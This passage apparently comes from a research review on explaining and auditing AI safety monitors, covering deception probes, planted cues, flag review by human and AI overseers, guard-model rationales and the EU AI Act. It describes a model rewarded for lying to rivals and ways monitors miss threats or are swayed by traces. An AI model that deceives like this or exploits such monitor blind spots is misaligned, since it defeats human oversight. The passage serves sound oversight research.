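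A monitor's reliance on phrasing is similarly hard to spot. If a probe responds to prompts that begin with "How to make", an attribution map might highlight "How" or "make" in one flagged prompt, and a reviewer would probably dismiss that as noise. A reviewer would notice the pattern only by comparing many flagged prompts with harmless ones that begin the same way.

Newer studies have extended planted-cue tests to larger language models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in movie reviews and traced how a language model processed them. Early MLP layers enriched the representation of the name, and later attention heads attended to it and changed the prediction. An attribution method based on those heads separated planted names from other words better than existing methods did. The model also began to form its prediction before it had processed the whole review. Like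 earlier planted-cue tests, however, the study tested whether a method could find a cue that was already known.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, address unsuspected cues directly, and they don't use attributions to find them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads unlabeled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text has the pattern.
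2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening step looks at texts where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. If the classifier chooses that label unusually often, the pattern stays on the list.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of each text and preserves the meaning. The pattern counts as a cue if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

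One procedure tests whether a classifier uses a pattern found in its training data. For classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa, although both models had the same training data. A pattern's presence in the data therefore doesn't prove that a particular classifier uses it. For sentiment classifiers, the procedure confirmed no patterns.

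The method can still miss a cue that the language model never proposes. Some of the confirmed cues may also be wrong. When a text contains several patterns, the default procedure removes them together, so a pattern that has no effect on the classifier can be credited with the effect of another. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version, which removes one pattern at a time, on toxic comments.

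### Cues that always coincide

Sometimes the available data cannot show which of two cues a monitor uses. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a study from September 2026, demonstrates this with a game. A system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

Suppose a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In these conversations, the model is always supposed to answer with the true bit, so a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer would have identical labels. The study calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

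In a version of Gemma-2-9B that researchers had rewarded for lying to rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

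Ordinary testing doesn't reveal whether a monitor relies on surface cues. Two probes on Llama-3.1-8B were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but when rivals replaced the allies in the same conversations, the probes' AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

Attributions computed on the ally conversations don't reveal it either. In this invented example, the activation has one coordinate for the true bit and one for the prescribed answer, with −1 standing for a bit of 0:

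| Conversation | True bit | Prescribed answer | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rival | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An exact attribution can show that a probe uses only coordinate 1, but the auditor still has to work out what coordinate 1 represents. In the ally conversations, it matches the true bit and the prescribed answer equally well. Only the rival conversations show that it represents the true bit. Randomizing the probe's weights wouldn't distinguish the two interpretations, because the attribution would change under either one.

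Wang and colleagues' probes had a less extreme version of this problem. Harmfulness and the style of the harmful collection nearly always occurred together in the training data, whereas the harmless rewrites had that style without the harm. Such examples are easy to write for harmful prompts but much harder to get for deception, because a developer needs labeled cases in which the model really deceived someone. The game is also a simplified case, since its answers are one token long and its prompt states the secret bit.

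### Testing one flag with paired prompts

Suppose a monitor flags "How to kill a Python process" and its attribution map highlights "kill". At least three explanations fit. The most obvious is that the monitor responds to the word "kill" wherever it occurs. It may instead respond to the phrase "How to kill", since the activation at "kill" also contains information about the words before it. Or, if the map attributes the final score to words, the monitor may be detecting harm to living things and mistaking the programming language for a snake.

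An auditor can tell these apart by changing one part of the prompt at a time and rerunning both the monitored model and the monitor. The table shows what each hypothetical monitor would do.

| Prompt | Responds to "kill" | Responds to "How to kill" | Mistakes Python for a snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Python process | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| How to stop a Python process | No flag | No flag | No flag |
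| My Python process is stuck and I have to kill it | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| How to kill a Linux process | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| How to kill a coworker | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| I want my coworker dead. What are my options? | No flag | No flag | Flag |

Replacing the highlighted word, the most natural test, gives the same result for all three monitors, so it confirms that "kill" matters but doesn't show why. The third and fourth prompts distinguish the explanations. The first two monitors rely on wording, so they miss the threat in the last prompt, which doesn't contain "kill".

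One pair of prompts is not enough, since any edit can also change the length, tone or topic of a prompt. The auditor should try several replacements for each part and compare the monitor's scores as well as its flags. If, in existing traffic, the monitor flags harmless prompts that contain "kill" far more often than other harmless prompts, the problem probably extends beyond this example.

The effect of one cue can also depend on another. Suppose the original prompt scores 2.0. It scores 1.2 without "How to", 0.4 without "kill" and 0.2 without either. Removing "kill" therefore lowers the score by 1.6 when "How to" is present but by only 1.0 when it isn't. With the prompt that lacks both as the baseline, Shapley values would assign 1.3 to "kill" and 0.5 to "How to". These averages are correct, but they hide the fact that "kill" raises the score more after "How to", which is visible only in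 the four separate scores.

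## How overseers use explanations of flags

An overseer who reviews a flag can dismiss it as a false alarm or escalate it. If similar false alarms recur, someone also has to repair the monitor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, which overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system. An explanation can be useful for reviewing flags but not for repairing the monitor, or the reverse. A developer who learns that a monitor responds to "How to kill" knows which training examples to add, but a reviewer looking at "How to kill a Python process" can see that it is harmless without the explanation.

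### Accuracy, confidence and readiness to escalate

An explanation can make reviewers better at telling real cases from false alarms, or it can simply make them escalate more or less often. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Let H be the share of real cases that a reviewer escalates, F the share of false alarms that the reviewer escalates, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

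d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity, d′, is higher when the reviewer separates the two kinds of flag better. The criterion, c, is lower when the reviewer is readier to escalate. In this invented example, 20 of 100 flags are real:

| Effect of the explanation | Real cases escalated | False alarms escalated | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 72 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
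| Better discrimination | 18 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 82 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Readier to escalate | 19 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 51 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Readier to dismiss | 12 of 20 | 11 of 80 | 81 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Because most of the flags are false alarms, a reviewer who gets better at telling real cases from false alarms and one who just dismisses more flags reach almost the same accuracy. But the reviewer who just dismisses more flags misses eight real cases instead of two. An experiment that reports only accuracy would not show this difference.

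An explanation might also make the reviewer more confident without changing any number in the table. That can still do harm, because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

### Whether an explanation adds anything new

An attribution is computed from the monitor and its input, so it contains no new facts about the case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from such an explanation. The result also applies to probes if the reviewer has the complete text, because the text determines the activations. Explanations can help real reviewers only because people overlook details or don't know what those details mean.

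Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore measure an explanation's value for a particular decision. Let R(·) be the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who has only the information in the brackets but knows how it relates to the right answer. X is the case itself, A is the decision that a person makes without the explanation, and Z is the explanation. They define three main quantities:

- Theoretical value, R(X) − R(nothing): how much anyone could gain from using the case's details well.
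- Human-complementary value, R(A, X) − R(A): how much of that information people's own decisions leave unused. The part that the explanation supplies directly is R(A, Z) − R(A).
- Behavioral value: how much people's accuracy changes in an experiment when they get the explanation.

One test of an explanation is whether it gives reviewers information they didn't already have. Suppose 50 of 100 flags are real, and a reviewer without explanations escalates 40 of the real ones and 10 false alarms, for 80 correct decisions. An explanation that highlights a dangerous word in exactly the 50 conversations the reviewer escalated gives the reviewer no new information about which flags are real. One that highlights a hidden instruction in eight of the ten real cases the reviewer missed, and nothing elsewhere, could raise the number of correct decisions to 88.

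| Explanation | Accuracy from the explanation alone | Accuracy with the reviewer's decision | Gain over the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous word | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Hidden instruction | 58% | 88% | 8 points |

Judged alone, the dangerous word looks far more useful, but it only repeats what the reviewer already knew.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

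| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 points |
| Deception | Similar examples | +8 points |
| Deception | Words highlighted at random | +7 points |
| Sentiment | Four kinds, two sets of reviews | −2 to +1 points |

People were poor at spotting deception on their own, so explanations could add a lot. When they judged sentiment, their own decisions already captured nearly everything the explanations could offer.

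An improvement in people's decisions is not evidence that an attribution is faithful. Highlighting random words, which can't explain a classifier, helped almost as much as LIME did, and the confidence intervals overlap (3 to 10 points for random words and 7 to 13 for LIME). Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully.

The estimates of R are also less certain than the measured changes. Nearly every text is unique, so an ideal decision-maker could memorize the answers. To avoid this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman grouped similar texts, and the estimates depend on that grouping. They also applied the method to experiments whose results they already knew, which is an easier test than predicting new results.

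Another experiment applied the same approach to a task closer to repairing a monitor. It used two small language models, one of them trained on data that included toxic comments. A reviewer saw an input and its most important SAE features, and had to decide whether the model the features came from had seen toxic training data. The reviewer was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. Most of the useful information was in the top three features. Showing one or two features didn't change the reviewer's accuracy, while showing three raised it by 2 points and showing five by 4, still well below the accuracy the features made possible.

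### Human experiments on moderation

There is very little direct evidence on how people use explanations of a safety monitor's flags. The broader evidence on AI-assisted decisions is discouraging. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 experimental results in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Two experiments from 2026 more closely resemble flag review, but neither gave people an attribution of a safety monitor's score.

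Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, had 232 people judge whether conversations between humans and language models were toxic. Participants saw each conversation and an earlier verdict from one demographic group of annotators. The correct answer was the majority verdict of all annotators. Each participant judged seven conversations with each kind of help:

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
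| None beyond the earlier verdict | 49.8% |
| Signals based on SAE features | 48.0% |
| A model's prediction, without reasons | 48.2% |
| Signals chosen to complement the earlier verdict | 60.9% |

A language model produced the complementary signals. It was trained to name things in the conversation that should change the decision, given the earlier verdict, and it earned no reward for signals the text didn't support. The SAE-based signals were related to toxicity, but they were chosen without regard to what the earlier annotators had already noticed.

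The content of the signals probably mattered. One could object that the model learned to give no signals when the earlier verdict needed no correction, so the mere appearance of a signal could have hinted that the verdict was wrong. But the bare prediction gave an even more direct hint and didn't help.

These signals describe what an earlier reviewer missed, not why a monitor raised a flag. They could improve decisions even if they had no connection to the monitor's computation. They may be more useful than a faithful attribution to an overseer who has to choose between dismissing and escalating a flag, but they can't replace one for a developer who has to find the monitor's mistake.

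In the other experiment, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law each post broke. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested law with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone who had AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and incorrect advice on another.

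| AI advice | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% chose the right law | 82.0% chose the right law |
| Incorrect | 46.0% chose the right law | 74.0% chose the right law |

When the advice was correct, the difference was not statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to show that the two designs were equally good. Taking the percentages at face value, arguments for and against lead to better decisions overall if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. Decisions also took longer with these arguments, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204. The most damaging errors were those in which the AI suggested a law closely related to the correct one.

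The quality of people's own written reasons didn't differ reliably between the three groups, even though some groups made better choices. A team therefore shouldn't judge its reviewers' decisions by how well they explain them. The experiment didn't test how well people dismiss false alarms, because the AI gave advice only on posts that really were illegal.

Explanations can also save time. *XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) detects cheating in shooting games and uses SHAP to point moderators to suspicious moments. Moderators may otherwise watch hours of recordings before they confirm a ban. These pointers are useful because moderators can check them against the recording. But a moderator who watches only the highlighted moments sees the strongest evidence against a player and little of the ordinary play that might put it in context.

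### Probe scores and detailed traces for AI reviewers

An AI reviewer that reads a conversation already has most of the evidence, so it is also unclear how much an explanation of the flag adds. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compared deception monitors with and without access to a probe's score at every token, and described the improvement from the scores as "weak but encouraging".

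That comparison measures the probe's total contribution. A reviewer could use only the average of the token scores, so the improvement might not come from knowing where the probe fired. To test whether location helps, researchers could give one reviewer the token scores and another only their average. A third could get the same scores shuffled among the tokens, similar to the random highlights in the deception experiment.

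More detail can also make an AI reviewer worse. In September 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, tested how five language models reviewed another assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the customer reviews on display always revealed the error. Across 19 tasks and 4,551 judgments, only two things changed within a task:

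- The trace, an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its answer. There was no trace, a short one, a detailed one, or a detailed one with an additional claim to have verified a particular requirement. For incorrect recommendations, this claim was false.
- The labels on the customer reviews, which either did or didn't identify the restaurant.

The overseers rejected between 99% and 100% of the incorrect recommendations at every level of trace detail, and 98% of those rejections correctly named the requirement that the restaurant broke. But without labels, the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. The table shows this share for the three most susceptible overseers.

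| Overseer | No trace, no labels | Fullest trace, no labels | No trace, labels | Fullest trace, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The share without labels rose only from 22% to 30% for one older Claude Opus model and from 26% to 37% for another. Chen and colleagues found no reliable effect of the trace for either model.

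Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces changed the overseers' criterion (c) but not their sensitivity (d′). Overall, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Wrong rejections clearly rose, but the claim about sensitivity is less secure. When an overseer catches every error, the z-score of the hit rate is infinite, so the researchers had to apply a standard correction, and the resulting d′ depends partly on the number of trials.

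Without labels, overseers explained about 60% of their wrong rejections by saying they couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. With labels, none gave this reason, but some still rejected correct recommendations because one of the requirements wasn't confirmed by any customer review. A monitoring dashboard can easily avoid the first problem by showing whether each highlighted passage comes from the system prompt, the user, the model or a tool.

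The overseers' confidence wasn't always much lower when they were wrong. Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so sending only its low-confidence decisions to a human would catch few of its errors. Gemma's confidence was more informative, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances.

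Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is. Without labels, a detailed trace instead of none reduced misses from 1.4% to zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of all cases are bad, this is worthwhile once a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Bad cases are usually much rarer among the items a monitor reviews. If only one in 100 is bad, the same error rates imply that a miss has to be about 1,500 times as harmful. A miss might be that harmful if it involves help with a biological weapon, but not if it involves an insult.

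These traces gave the overseer reasons to approve the work, whereas an attribution usually gives reasons for a flag. An overseer might view a long list of such reasons with the same suspicion and dismiss it, or might find it convincing and escalate. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, and it didn't test errors that the visible evidence doesn't reveal.

### Written reasons from guard models

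Guard models that write out their reasons are the main alternative to importance scores. A written reason can express a relation, such as "the user asks the agent to hide the payment from her manager", which a list of separate word scores can't. But the written reason isn't guaranteed to match what determined the verdict.

*MoMoE* (2025) combines the votes of several classifiers to moderate Reddit comments. A language model then writes a summary for moderators from a record of the decision. The summary gives the leading classifier's weight and the number of classifiers that agreed, both taken from the record. It also lists, in the same format, up to three passages that "likely led to" the outcome, which are the language model's guesses.

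In November 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, measured how often written reasons are wrong. They tested guards that judge memes, which combine an image with text, on four datasets. Their method splits each rationale into small factual claims, such as the presence of an object or its relation to another, and has a model check each claim against the image. They also compare the rationale's account of the harm with human labels. This gives four kinds of error:

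- Unsupported visual facts: the rationale describes something that the image doesn't show.
- Over-flagging: the guard calls a harmless meme harmful and invents a harm.
- Under-flagging: the guard calls a harmful meme harmless and mentions no harm.
- Mis-attribution: the guard correctly calls a meme harmful but gives the wrong harm or target.

When the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL wrote rationales without any special procedure, 19% to 27% of its visual claims were unsupported, depending on the dataset. The 32-billion-parameter version was no better, at 19% to 31%. Errors about objects' properties and relations, which often determine whether a meme is harmful, were more common than errors about whether objects were present.

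More accurate guard models didn't reliably produce better explanations. On one dataset, the MIND procedure raised the larger model's accuracy from 60.5% to 68.6%, but the share of supported claims in its explanations fell from 69.1% to 55.6%.

Even among rationales without unsupported visual facts, the smaller model's average rate for the other three errors was 19% to 27%. This average mixes wrong verdicts with wrong reasons, because over-flagging and under-flagging occur only when the verdict is wrong. Mis-attribution, the third error, can accompany a correct verdict, so an overseer who checks only the verdict would miss it and could escalate a real case to the wrong team.

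Some guards can crop or enlarge parts of an image before they answer, but they often don't. With one such method, the smaller model used a tool on only 21% to 28% of the memes in three datasets. The correction that Wang and colleagues propose, TCG-RL, trains the guard to use tools when they help:

1. A fixed model writes a reference rationale without tools, and a checker calculates the share of its visual claims that the image supports.
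2. The guard in training writes its own rationale and may use tools. The checker scores it in the same way.
3. The guard receives a bonus if its score is clearly higher than the reference, a penalty if it is clearly lower, and neither if the scores are close.
4. Training adds this to rewards for a correct verdict, a well-grounded rationale and the right format.

The table compares the smaller model before and after this training. The attribution score is 100% minus the average rate of over-flagging, under-flagging and mis-attribution.

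| Dataset | Supported visual claims | Attribution score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 73.3% → 94.5% | 80.7% → 82.7% | 66.4% → 78.0% |
| Harm-P | 76.4% → 97.0% | 76.6% → 76.8% | 56.9% → 65.3% |
| MAMI | 81.4% → 97.8% | 75.9% → 86.0% | 71.4% → 77.3% |
| PrideMM | 75.7% → 95.8% | 72.7% → 78.5% | 60.2% → 76.8% |

The training nearly eliminates unsupported descriptions but improves the interpretation of harm much less. On Harm-P, the guard describes images almost perfectly and is still wrong about a third of the memes. An overseer who trusts the verdict after finding the description correct would often be misled.

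The improvement in supported claims may also be overstated, because training rewarded the same kind of score that the evaluation used, and a guard can raise that score by leaving out uncertain claims. Wang and colleagues report that the new rationales are more concise, which they count as an advantage.

A rationale can pass all these checks and still be unfaithful, since the checks compare it with the image and the human labels, not with the guard's computation. For example, a guard might flag every meme with a certain font and then accurately describe an insult in the picture. Its rationale would help an overseer decide about that meme, but it wouldn't show a developer that the guard was reacting to the font. The developer could discover this by changing the font and rerunning the guard.

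### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on explanations and human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as some systems for hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers products under existing EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. An AI system can be high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one.

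Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers also have to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

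- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

Neither article requires feature attributions or sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. A provider could try to meet the interpretation requirement with attributions, written reasons or good instructions. But an explanation that overseers routinely misread would only weakly support a claim that they can interpret the output correctly. The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues suggests that presentation also affects automation bias, since a single suggestion with a rationale led many more people to follow wrong advice.

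For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. An explanation from the system itself can't provide this independent check.

Most monitors for general-purpose chatbots probably fall outside these two articles, because screening conversations for misuse is not in itself a high-risk use under Annex III. A monitor built into a high-risk system, such as an agent that evaluates job applicants, would be subject to them as part of that system. A monitor could also count as a safety component. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows this term to systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Whether a monitor with that purpose is high-risk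 also depends on the product or infrastructure it belongs to.

The requirements do not apply yet. According to a statement by the Council of the EU, the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them after delays to technical standards and national enforcement structures made compliance harder than expected. Under the amended Article 113, Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I.
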